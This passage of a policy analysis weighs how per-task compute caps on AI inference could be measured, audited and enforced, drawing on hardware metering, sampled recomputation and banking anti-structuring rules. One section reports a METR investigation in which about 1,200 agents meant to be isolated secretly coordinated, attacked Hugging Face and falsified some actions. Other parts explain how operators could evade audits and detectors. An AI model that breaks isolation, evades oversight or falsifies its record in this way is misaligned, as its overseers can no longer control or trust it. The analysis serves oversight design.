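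Token counts omit some computation. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, keeping only those before the first mistake. The rejected drafts use compute but are not included in the usage record. Ansari considered including a method of accounting for them but found at most one academic source and no provider that offered it.

Providers also run classifiers that check requests and answers for misuse. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company's compute use, serving customers takes 19% and these classifiers take 4%, so the classifiers add about a fifth to the compute behind an average request. A law would have to specify whether the classifiers' compute counts towards the customer's cap. If it did, careful checking would leave less compute for the task, and customers would have a reason to prefer providers that check less.

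Providers know the sizes of their models, so they can do the conversion to FLOP themselves. A regulator could ask providers to report FLOP, publish the rules for calculating it, and let them disclose model sizes in confidence. This would remove the largest source of error, as long as providers report honestly.

### Choosing the legal unit

Cloud companies usually rent out computing power by the chip-hour, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists chip-hours among the data they already collect. It also describes a proposal for these companies to track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

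Chip-hours are a less reliable measure for a single request, because they depend on how many other requests the chips are processing at the same time. A chip that generates text spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. It can use each fetched parameter for many customers, so providers run requests together in batches. Suppose a set of chips can generate either 50 tokens per second for one customer or 40 tokens per second for each of 64 customers. A 10,000-token answer requires the same number of FLOP either way, but it takes 200 seconds of the chips' time if it runs alone, while its share is only about 4 seconds if it runs in the full batch.

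Chips also differ in how much computation they do in an hour. One B200 does the work of ten H100s, by the figures in Aguirre's essay. Larsen and Dean would convert all chips into "H100-equivalents", which requires someone to keep a table of conversion rates up to date. Counting FLOP has a milder form of the same problem. Newer chips gain some of their speed by using shorter, less precise numbers, so the law would have to specify how much an operation on those numbers counts.

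A building's total energy use is easy to measure, but the amount used by a single task is very hard to isolate. An H100 draws about 700 watts and would take about 17 minutes at top speed to do 10^18 FLOP, using about 0.2 kilowatt-hours. A 100-megawatt data centre uses that much in less than a hundredth of a second. None of the providers Ansari examined reports energy per request, though Ansari expects the EU's rules on data-centre energy reporting to push them towards it.

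Money is the unit customers understand best, but prices can change while the computation stays the same, as ARC Prize's changing cost estimates for o3 showed. OpenAI also charges different prices for faster and slower service. A company that uses its own model internally may not charge itself anything.

| Unit | Who measures it now | Main difficulty for a per-task cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Providers, for each request | The same count can mean a hundredfold difference in compute |
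| FLOP | Providers could calculate it | Requires the model's size and detailed counting rules |
| Chip-hours | Cloud companies, for each customer | Depends on the chip and on how many requests share it |
| Energy | Data centres, for whole facilities | Nobody reports it for each request |
| Money | Providers, for each customer | Prices change, and internal use may have none |

FLOP is the best of these units for a legal limit, because a limit in FLOP allows the same amount of computation whether the model is small or large. Companies could calculate their FLOP use from the token records they already keep. Chip-hours are more useful for checking an operator's honesty, because an inspector can count the chips and work out how much computing they could have done.

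### What Ansari's ratings cover

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference, of which six monitor it, seven verify the evidence and seven enforce limits. Fifteen are "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Two are "near-term" (roughly two to three years of work), two are rated "requires R&D" (five to ten years), and one is "speculative" (it exists only as an academic idea).

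Ansari then rates how well each mechanism would hold up against someone trying to defeat it. The twelve cases combine three levels of resources with four roles: the developer, the deployer who operates the model, the user, and a person who retrains the model. These are the ratings for the mechanisms closest to a compute cap.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Cases rated adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
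|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Currently deployable | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasoning and cache accounting | Currently deployable | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Rate limiting | Currently deployable | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Energy and cost monitoring | Speculative | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Token accounting relies on a record that the operator writes and could falsify, and none of its three adequate ratings involves a dishonest operator. Ansari rates no mechanism as adequate against a state that runs its own models, and rates 17 as inadequate. Such a state owns the servers, so it can ignore a commercial provider's filters and quotas.

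The three partial ratings in that case went to secure hardware enclaves, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and rate limiting. The rating for rate limiting looks generous. Ansari reasons that the state would still need a commercial platform to reach a large scale, but a state with enough chips of its own would not.

The taxonomy's method has other weak points. "Currently deployable" describes the technology a provider sells and doesn't mean that a complete enforcement system is ready. The evidence is documentation from one day in May 2026, covering three providers in detail and Amazon more briefly. Ansari assigned all the ratings, and a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. One of the two disagreements concerned signed tool calls, which Ansari considers the most robust mechanism.

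The scale is also inconsistent in places. Ansari rates energy monitoring as speculative, even though data centres already have power meters and providers choose not to report energy for each request. Data on which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses are also visible only inside the company, yet Ansari rates logging them as near-term. By that standard, energy monitoring should be near-term too.

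### A log of every workload

An operator who isn't trusted has to give inspectors evidence they can check. Larsen and Dean designed a workload log to provide it, in support of their proposed cap on research compute. The log records the chip-hours, chip type and time window of every job on the operator's chips. For inference jobs, it also records the model, the account, the number of tokens and whether the output later goes into training. The operator keeps the transcript unless an agreement with the customer forbids it.

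Entries for research jobs include pointers to the other jobs and agents they started. To check a per-task cap, an auditor could follow these pointers from one job to all the work that came from it and add up the compute used. The log has no such pointers for outside customers, whose scaffolds may run on their own machines. The log could therefore help trace an internal project like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, but not an equally large project that a customer ran through an ordinary account.

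The company then adds up its chip-hours and sorts the jobs by purpose, using AI and human reviewers. It might publish the result every two weeks, with descriptions of, say, 30 projects chosen at random from those it classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor checks the figures.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the audit into two tasks, checking that the company uses its declared compute as allocated and checking that it has no undeclared compute. The log helps only with the first task, so the auditor also needs a reliable inventory of chips for the second. Electricity use and heat can help reveal undeclared data centres, although power use alone cannot distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

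Larsen and Dean think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of their scheme. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail, so the 6% is better read as a target than as a measured error rate.

An audit with a 6% error could show whether a company had made the large cut in research compute that Larsen and Dean propose, but that error is much too large for a cap on individual tasks. Bornstein and Bedi's figures imply that OpenAI's customers use about 2.8×10^25 FLOP in two weeks. An audit that missed 6% of that would miss 1.7×10^24 FLOP, more than 60 times the writing-only estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof. The missed compute would also be enough for about 40,000 break-ins like the one at Zero Energy, even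 at the high estimate of compute per break-in.

### Recomputing a sample

Inspectors can test whether log entries are true by rerunning some of the work. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) lists this "sampled recomputation" among the ways to show that an operator's chips only run inference from permitted models. The operator records each request, the output, the model and the random choices used to generate the tokens, and commits to those records before learning which ones the inspector will pick. The inspector runs the same model on the same input and compares the results. The comparison has to tolerate small differences, because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next.

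Checking an output is faster than generating it because the inspector already has all the tokens, so the model can process them in parallel instead of producing them one after another. Both take about the same total FLOP.

The formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance of catching a cheat, if p is the share of false records and k is the number of random reruns.

If 1% of the records are false, rerunning 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding a false one. If one record in a million is false, the chance is only 0.03%. Sampling can therefore detect widespread cheating but would probably miss a single hidden task.

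Inspectors can improve their odds of finding falsified records by sampling in proportion to compute, so that they check large jobs more often. A job as large as the writing-only estimate for Navier–Stokes would make up about 0.09% of OpenAI's customer traffic over two weeks. If the operator had falsified all of that job's records, inspectors would need about 3,200 reruns for a 95% chance of checking at least one of them.

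A successful rerun is good evidence that the declared model produced the declared output from the declared input. It confirms the token count, and an inspector who can see the model's design can also calculate the FLOP. But if an operator recorded every input and output accurately while listing a huge project as thousands of small, unrelated tasks, every rerun would still match. Recomputation also cannot find work that the operator never recorded, so Lui pairs it with measures to account for undeclared computation.

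*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for countries that don't trust each other. Physical taps on the network cables would provide evidence of what enters and leaves the servers. A separate, isolated system would check the declared work and release only a report in an agreed format. Neither country would have to trust the other's digital equipment. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of the same design, doesn't cover data centres that the inspectors don't know about.

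Opinions differ on how soon these measures could work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* guesses that its measures, which include recomputation, might take about a year to put in place. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, judged that the tools were not ready to deploy in December. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It proposes that inspectors first check whether the jobs that use the most compute are capabilities research, and that they could also put time limits on agents. Finding the largest jobs is easier than measuring every task exactly, which may explain some of the disagreement.

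Cryptography could in theory replace the reruns. A zero-knowledge proof would show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model or the input, but Ansari reports that producing such proofs for frontier models takes orders of magnitude more computation than is practical. Secure enclaves, which are closer to use, are isolated parts of a chip or server that can sign a statement of what software they are running. The hardware is on sale, but none of the providers Ansari examined offers enclaves through its ordinary inference service.

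### Telling training from inference

A treaty that bans training and permits inference, like MIRI's draft, needs a way to tell the two apart without trusting the operator. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. During that time the chip sat idle, generated text, read prompts, trained a small model or ran other programs. Kimpson then fitted a detector only to the recordings of idle time and inference, so that it would flag anything else.

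The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including deliberately disguised training. It also ran continuously over a day of recordings in which short periods of training alternated with inference. It caught all 188 training periods tested, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Earlier detectors learned from examples of both training and inference. Two studies from 2026 that Kimpson cites reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but in one of them detection fell to 43% against a disguise the detector had not been fitted to. Kimpson's detector avoids this weakness by learning only what permitted work looks like, so its reliability depends heavily on the reference recordings. If they leave out some kind of permitted work, the detector may raise alarms almost constantly, but the inspector would at least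 know that something is wrong. If the operator tampers with the recordings, the detector can miss hidden training and raise no alarm.

The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. It did not test the detector against an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise to avoid detection. The laboratory result is encouraging, but the method is still a long way from being a system that inspectors could use across a data centre.

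Even a perfect version of the detector would do little to enforce a cap on inference, because it uses the pattern of the current and ignores its strength. It can identify the kind of work but not the amount, so a single enormous inference task would look like permitted work. A similar sensor might detect inference on chips the operator had declared idle, but Kimpson did not test that.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

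A limit built into the chip would not depend on the operator's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which small security circuits hold a usage allowance that shrinks with each authorized computation. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner obtains a new signed licence. The design uses about 10,000 of these circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

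*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes placing a "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside a secure enclosure. This processor would monitor the instructions and data entering and leaving the chip, and it could count FLOP across several chips without counting the same work twice. A single sealed unit is easier to protect than thousands of circuits spread over a chip, but its failure would disable the whole system. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

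The cheapest option is to use the performance counters that H100s already have, which track FLOP, memory use and power. Engineers built these counters to find faults, and someone who controls the machine's low-level software can interfere with them. The counters would therefore suit a domestic rule for cooperative companies better than a treaty between rivals.

A secure meter would give an inspector a total for each chip that the operator could not easily falsify, but it would not show what the compute was used for. Suppose each chip's licence allows 10^21 FLOP, which an H100 at top speed would use in about 12 days. The operator could run a thousand tasks of 10^18 FLOP or use the whole allowance on one. With 10,000 chips, the operator could put 10^25 FLOP into one task without a new licence. The licence therefore limits only the operator's total, and the issuer would need another way to learn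 about individual tasks.

None of these designs had a working prototype when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed them, and the paper rates on-chip metering as requiring R&D. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, metered chips would be widespread enough sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Owners could still run older, unmetered chips after that.

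### Open-weight models on private hardware

When a person runs an open-weight model on rented chips, the cloud company has a record of who rented the chips, how many and for how long, though it may have no token counts. If the person owns the chips, there is no provider to keep a record or apply a limit. The scaffold may still count tokens, but its owner can change or remove the counter.

Ansari concludes that most controls on inference become ineffective here and that governments would have to control the hardware instead. Inference networks that split one request among machines in several countries make this even harder, because each machine's owner handles only part of the work.

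A private owner's budget also limits compute. Eight H100s running at a tenth of their top speed would need about a year to do the amount of computing in the writing-only estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof, but 14 hours for the high estimate for the Zero Energy break-in. If the owner had a capable enough model, lack of compute would not prevent the break-in.

Controlling the hardware requires knowing where it is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. US policymakers increasingly favour technology that verifies a chip's location to catch smuggling. This technology could show that a chip was in the wrong country, but not how much inference it was running or for what task.

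## What counts as one task, and who is spending on it

A per-task cap needs a rule for where one task ends and the next begins, and a way to identify who is behind each request. Providers have never needed such a rule because they charge by the token. If the law defines a task too narrowly, users can split a large job into pieces that each stay below the cap. A definition that is too broad would count a customer's unrelated jobs as one task.

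### Five definitions and three examples

Suppose the cap is 10 million tokens and everyone uses the same model, so tokens can stand in for FLOP. In the first example, a programmer's agent maintains a codebase for a year, processing 2 million tokens on each of 250 working days. Steady use is common; Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In the second example, 30 mathematicians each use 8 million tokens to find one lemma (a result that helps prove a larger one), and the lemmas together prove a major theorem. In the third, a company's support agent answers 1,000 customers with similar problems in one day, using 20,000 tokens per chat.

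| Definition of a task | Codebase | Proof | Support chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One session (a day's work, a lemma or a chat) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One account in one month | Stopped after 5 days | Allowed | Stopped after 500 chats |
| One stated goal | Depends on the wording | Stopped if everyone names the theorem | Depends on the wording |
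| Every computation that fed an output | Stopped after 5 days | Stopped | Allowed |

The proof is the kind of concentrated effort a cap would be meant to limit, and it takes 240 million tokens in all. The other two are ordinary business. None of the five definitions classifies all three correctly.

Providers also have trouble identifying sessions. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it can't reliably group the separate requests from customers' software into sessions, though it can in its own product, Claude Code. Elsewhere, the customer's scaffold controls when a session starts and can start a new one whenever compute use nears the cap.

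An account's monthly total is easy to count, but it mostly measures the size of the customer. If a task is defined by the user's stated goal, its size depends on how the user words that goal. "Fix today's bugs" is a small task and "keep this software working" is a very large one, although the agent does the same work under both.

The last definition is Aguirre's Output Compute without the training. It is the only one that can stop the proof and still allow the chats without relying on what users say. It allows the chats because no chat affects another. But if the support agent adds what it learns to a shared help document, the thousandth chat depends on the other 999, and the total is 20 million tokens. In the proof, the cap would apply to whoever combined the lemmas. That person may have used very little compute and may not know how much the lemmas took, and could avoid the cap by doing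 the last step by hand.

### When a person restarts the count

Aguirre's count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. This would keep the codebase under the cap if the programmer's own edits restart the count, but it could also keep the proof under the cap, since each mathematician might rewrite a lemma before passing it on.

Keep the Future Human gives no test for what counts as a significant change, and records of how people work with agents suggest that any test would be awkward. Anthropic found that the median stretch of work between human messages in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. If every reply restarted the count, the typical user would never get near a cap. About a third of human interruptions supply missing technical context or a correction. When the agent stops by itself, it is most often to offer a choice between approaches. If choosing the second approach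 is a significant change, a user can restart the count with one click. If it isn't, a programmer who tests and approves every change all year still reaches the cap in the first week.

Users' habits would also affect the count. New users let the agent act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who have used it for about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The same work could count as one task for an experienced programmer and dozens for a beginner. Anthropic argues against rules that prescribe how humans must be involved, such as by approving every action, because they add friction without necessarily improving safety. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the figures do support it for the purpose of counting tasks.

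Whether the restart is a flaw depends on what the cap is for. Aguirre worries most about AI systems that escape human control, and the restart at least keeps a person involved, who has to rework the material every 10 million tokens. The rule does almost nothing to prevent misuse, because the person reworking the material is the one who wants the result.

### What it costs to split a job

Independent attempts divide among accounts without any loss. Serial work has to carry its state forward, so each session must read notes from the one before and write notes for the next. If the job needs J tokens of work, the cap is C and each session spends h tokens on the handover, then:

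**sessions needed = J ÷ (C − h), rounded up**

The table applies this to a job of 200 million tokens, the high estimate for the Zero Energy break-in, with 100,000 tokens per session for the handover. This handover allowance is generous, at about the length of a novel.

| Cap (tokens) | Sessions needed | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 21 | about 1% |
| 1 million | 223 | about 11% |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 100% |

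Splitting a task adds a lot of compute only when the cap is not much larger than the notes passed between the parts. A cap of 200,000 tokens is less than o3 used on a single puzzle in 2024, even with the smaller of its two compute budgets.

These figures assume that rereading cached text counts little toward the allowance. If it counts in full, the notes and the rest of the transcript both use up allowance at every step, but a new session shortens the transcript. The 100-step agent described earlier processes about 5 million tokens in one session. Two sessions of 50 steps, with 10,000 tokens of notes carried into the second, process about 3 million. Splitting a task can therefore reduce the metered total, and programmers already have an honest reason to do it.

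Some work is hard to split. Notes lose information, which probably helps explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much worse on ARC-AGI-3 with the scaffold that carried forward only its notes. The loss would probably be smaller for the job above, because it needs notes only 20 times, while that test relied on them between requests throughout. Long arguments whose intermediate steps mean little on their own should suffer most. Work is also hard to split among agents who must follow each other closely, because every message uses some of each reader's allowance. If each message had 100 readers, as assumed earlier, each agent in the Navier–Stokes run would have used about 13.5 million tokens on reading alone.

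Most split jobs would leave few traces on the network. The method Seferis and Fist propose for catching customers who divide a training run doesn't carry over to inference. It adds up one customer's successive jobs and combines parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. Copies of a model in training normally exchange about as much data as the model itself contains after every step, or roughly 200 gigabytes for 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. During inference, a 100,000-token note passed between copies is about 400 kilobytes, which is half a million times smaller. Seferis and Fist say their method fails when jobs exchange almost no data, which is normal for split inference. They also assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can do the work, which is plausible for frontier training but not for running a model.

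### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

Agents can also pool their budgets without any user planning it. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on separate exercises in a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI let examine the records, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Over about five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

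METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Several of the group's practices matter for a cap. Coordinators had recruiters look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own exercise but inform the others. About ten hours after opening the shared message board, one agent gave a dossier of its research to a newcomer, which became a leading coordinator. Nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had at some point worked on assignments traceable to that coordinator.

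Under a cap of 10 million tokens per agent, 1,200 agents could use 12 billion tokens on one project. The operator's records would not have shown this, because OpenAI believed the agents were working separately and would have honestly logged 1,200 tasks. The workload log that Larsen and Dean propose records which jobs started which others, but these agents had not started one another. Output Compute would group them together, since a message from one agent could change what another did, but only after someone had found the messages.

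The case provides less evidence about how much a group can achieve with a pooled budget. During the period METR examined, the group never found the general method it sought for cheating the test, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

METR's investigation gives an idea of what attribution costs. The team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and the company's cooperation, and used roughly $400,000 of model access to analyse them. That is about $300 per transcript, more than the $168 median cost of the Zero Energy break-in. The investigators wanted to know much more than who had worked with whom, so a narrower check would be cheaper. Even so, they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they found that about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had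 falsified.

### Linking accounts to one user

The best public evidence on linking accounts comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on answers from Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation. By Anthropic's count, the laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

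That averages about 670 exchanges per account. If each exchange took 10,000 tokens, the average account would have used 6.7 million tokens, which is within a cap of 10 million. Together the accounts would have used 160 billion, more than the agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem. But Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each, so an account-level limit could have caught many of them.

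Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their platforms. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

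So a provider can link thousands of accounts when it has a strong reason to look. But these campaigns were detectable because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. A single long job wouldn't show that pattern, because its 21 sessions would contain different requests, sent one after another, perhaps through a reseller. Anthropic describes one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic also can't count the campaigns it missed.

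A user can also divide work between companies. If three providers each applied the cap separately, a customer of all three would get three times the allowance. Just Security reports that three leading US developers disclosed copying campaigns that February. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities, which helps them recognize the same user but does not give them a total of that user's compute across companies.

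### How banks add up cash

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In the United States they must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers can try to avoid this by making several smaller deposits. In 1987 the Treasury began requiring banks to add related transactions together, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The current rule, set out in eCFR's *Aggregation*, treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one. The bank must combine transactions if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day.

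A second rule makes the splitting itself a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone to cause a bank to fail to file a report in order to evade the requirement. The regulatory definition of structuring, reproduced in QuickCen's *31 CFR 1010.100(xx) General definitions*, covers transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, by one person or several together. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

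The adding-up rule needs no proof of intent, but it covers only one bank and one day. The ban on splitting applies across banks and days, but prosecutors must show why the customer split the money. A law on inference could copy both, since each covers cases the other misses. Providers would combine all the use they knew to be by or for one person, and dividing a job to stay under the cap would be an offence. The offence would make an exact definition of a task less important. It should deter companies that have a business to lose, but it would do less to deter someone already planning a break-in.

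Resellers fit this scheme fairly well. *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, considers a customer who gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both, and an institution's duty to combine payments depends on what it knows. An AI provider is in the same position as the company when one person buys access through two resellers, provided the resellers tell it who their customers are.

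Even with cash, deciding who counts as one person takes judgement. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank may overturn that presumption if, for example, the businesses share staff and premises or pay each other's bills. The guidance says of such decisions, "There are no universal rules applicable to any situation."

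The system is expensive given how few of these reports investigators use. Financial institutions filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% in the government's main database. Banks told GAO that the adding-up rules were costly and sometimes unclear. One large bank reads the rules as requiring it to record who is making any cash transaction of $500 or more, while three others record this only above $10,000. Combined reports can also be hard to use, and some at one bank named more than 750 parties. The Treasury set the $10,000 figure in 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have removed at least 90% of the reports in each fiscal year from 2014 to 2023. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties were still pressing for an increase (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

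The ban on splitting has also hurt people who had done nothing else wrong. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an inspector general's report, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had enforced the ban mainly against people whose money was legal, and had compromised the rights of some of them. Investigators relied primarily on the pattern of the transactions, according to a passage quoted by Freeman Law. JD Supra's *IRS Will Adopt Common Sense Approach* reported that the IRS commissioner told lawmakers the agency would stop seizing legally earned money for splitting alone, unless the case was exceptional.

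### Where the comparison fails

A bank can add two deposits of $6,000 to get $12,000 without knowing what the money is for. Counting two jobs of 6 million tokens as one task of 12 million requires deciding whether they serve the same end. The banking rule avoids that question by counting deposits per person and per day, so it corresponds to the account definition, which allowed the proof and stopped the support desk.

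Mistakes also do more harm under a cap. A bank that wrongly combines two customers files an unnecessary form and both keep their money, whereas a provider that wrongly combines two jobs stops somebody's work. The pattern of use is also weaker evidence, because programmers routinely split work to keep contexts short or to let agents work in parallel. A prosecutor who relied on the pattern would probably catch even more innocent people than the tax investigators did.

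Ansari points out that identity checks on inference would have to cover huge numbers of small requests, many of which software generates automatically. Banks, which also verify their customers' identities, handle fewer and larger transactions. The model's developer, the company that offers it in a product and the product's user may all be separate parties, and each may see only part of the task. Finding the owner behind several corporate accounts is not getting easier, since in August 2026 the Treasury permanently ended the requirement for US companies to report who really owns them (Willkie, *FinCEN announces the end of BOI reporting for U.S. businesses*, 2026).

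### What privacy rules leave to look at

The text of the requests would be the best evidence that two sessions belong to one task, because it shows the goal and any notes passed between the sessions. It is also what customers most want to keep private. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs, because it reveals what people use the model for.

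Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their text. The log that Larsen and Dean propose would comply with these contracts. If a capping law made the same exception, anyone who wanted to split a job would have a reason to ask for zero retention. Without the exception, businesses would lose a protection they pay for and expect to last. Sharma, whose company sells data-privacy software, already complained in *Zero Should Mean Zero in ZDR* (2026) that changes to retention with the newest frontier models had made the promise of zero retention harder to keep.

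Providers could instead rely on payment details, timing and internet addresses, as Anthropic largely did in the copying case. Those records can also identify people, as when Anthropic used request details to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Providers could also store short digital fingerprints of each output and check whether they turn up in later inputs. That could catch notes copied between sessions without the provider keeping the text, but rewording the notes would defeat it, and a strict zero-retention contract might forbid even the fingerprints.

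Anthropic has called for research into privacy-preserving ways to link requests. Its current tools protect people's privacy by studying groups. Its analysis of agents sorts actions into clusters and automatically drops any cluster with too few customers, so the results leave out tasks that only a handful of people are attempting, which are the ones anyone enforcing a cap would be looking for.

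## Where a cap could be set without crippling civilian use

Even if providers could link every session to the right task, a regulator would still have to choose a number. A good cap would be higher than almost every legitimate task costs and lower than dangerous tasks need. Let F(C) be the share of legitimate tasks that cost no more than C, and G(C) the share of dangerous tasks that someone can complete for C or less. Then:

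**a cap of C stops 1 − F(C) of legitimate tasks and lets through G(C) of dangerous ones**

A higher cap allows more legitimate tasks but also more dangerous ones. A single cap can separate the two only if dangerous tasks generally need more compute than legitimate ones.

### What legitimate work costs

The value of the work gives a rough idea of what customers would pay. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, for METR, 2026) reported that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, at 50% reliability, on tasks with checkable answers. At $150 an hour, the rate METR (2026) used for human labour in a July study, 27 hours of a person's work would cost $4,050. A customer with a good checker who needs two attempts on average would therefore save money if each attempt cost less than about $2,000, and the model may cost far less.

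OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The cost per task depends on how many tasks the researcher runs and how long they last. Ten equal tasks in a day would cost $240 each, while a single task that ran for a five-day week would cost $12,000. Some of the money also goes on failed tasks. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

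OpenAI's researchers are at the high end of civilian use. ITPro reported that some of them use more than $7,000 of tokens a day. Their use has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). The company doesn't limit how much its staff can use, and they have little reason to economize.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's staff with outside customers, using Codex records up to June 2026.

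| | Personal accounts | Organizational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of all output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Compute use is very uneven. On personal accounts, fewer than 1% of users produced about a sixth of all output tokens with Codex, at least 16 times as much per person as the average user. Inside OpenAI, the median employee ran agents for 2.5 hours a day, while an employee at the 99th percentile ran several at once for a daily total of about 71 agent-hours. If each agent wrote 100 tokens per second at GPT-6 Astra's later price, the output would cost $45 a day for the median employee and about $1,280 at the 99th percentile.

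The difference between $45 and $2,400 is large but possible, because researchers use agents more than other staff do, the June count leaves out batch jobs, and rereading input also costs money. Use would also grow 16-fold in four months if it doubled every month.

Large requests have become common among ordinary customers too. In December 2025, 2.1% of personal Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. Johnston and colleagues used an AI classifier to estimate the hours from a small sample of users who allowed training on their data. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but a twelvefold rise is too large to be noise.

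### Why the two groups overlap

GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in at Zero Energy cost $168, which is 7% of what the median OpenAI researcher uses in a day, or about 34 minutes of steady use over an eight-hour day. At least one dangerous hacking task therefore costs less than a great deal of ordinary work, so no single cap could block that task without also blocking that work.

Legitimate and harmful uses would still overlap in how much compute they need, even if legitimate work came to need less. A company that tests its own network runs the same attack a criminal would, with the same model, so the two need about the same amount of compute. Biology has similar cases, since much of the knowledge that helps treat a disease can also help spread one. Ord points out that someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon may need high performance on only a few tasks. Such a person can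 use a lot of compute on each one, whereas a business that repeats a task every day has to limit how much it uses each time.

Some dangerous projects may need far more compute than most civilian work. A long automated effort to build a more capable AI model is a plausible example, but AI companies consider such work legitimate research, and their own projects would use a similar amount of compute.

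### Three possible caps

The first table converts three possible legal caps of $100, $10,000 and $1 million per task into other units. The FLOP range assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters. The low end assumes that every token is billed as output at $50 per million, and the high end uses the 85 cents per million that the AI Security Institute paid for agents that mostly reread their context.

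| Cap | Use by the median OpenAI researcher | Human labour at $150 an hour | Rough FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 4×10^17 to 2×10^19 |
| $10,000 | 4 working days | 67 hours | 4×10^19 to 2×10^21 |
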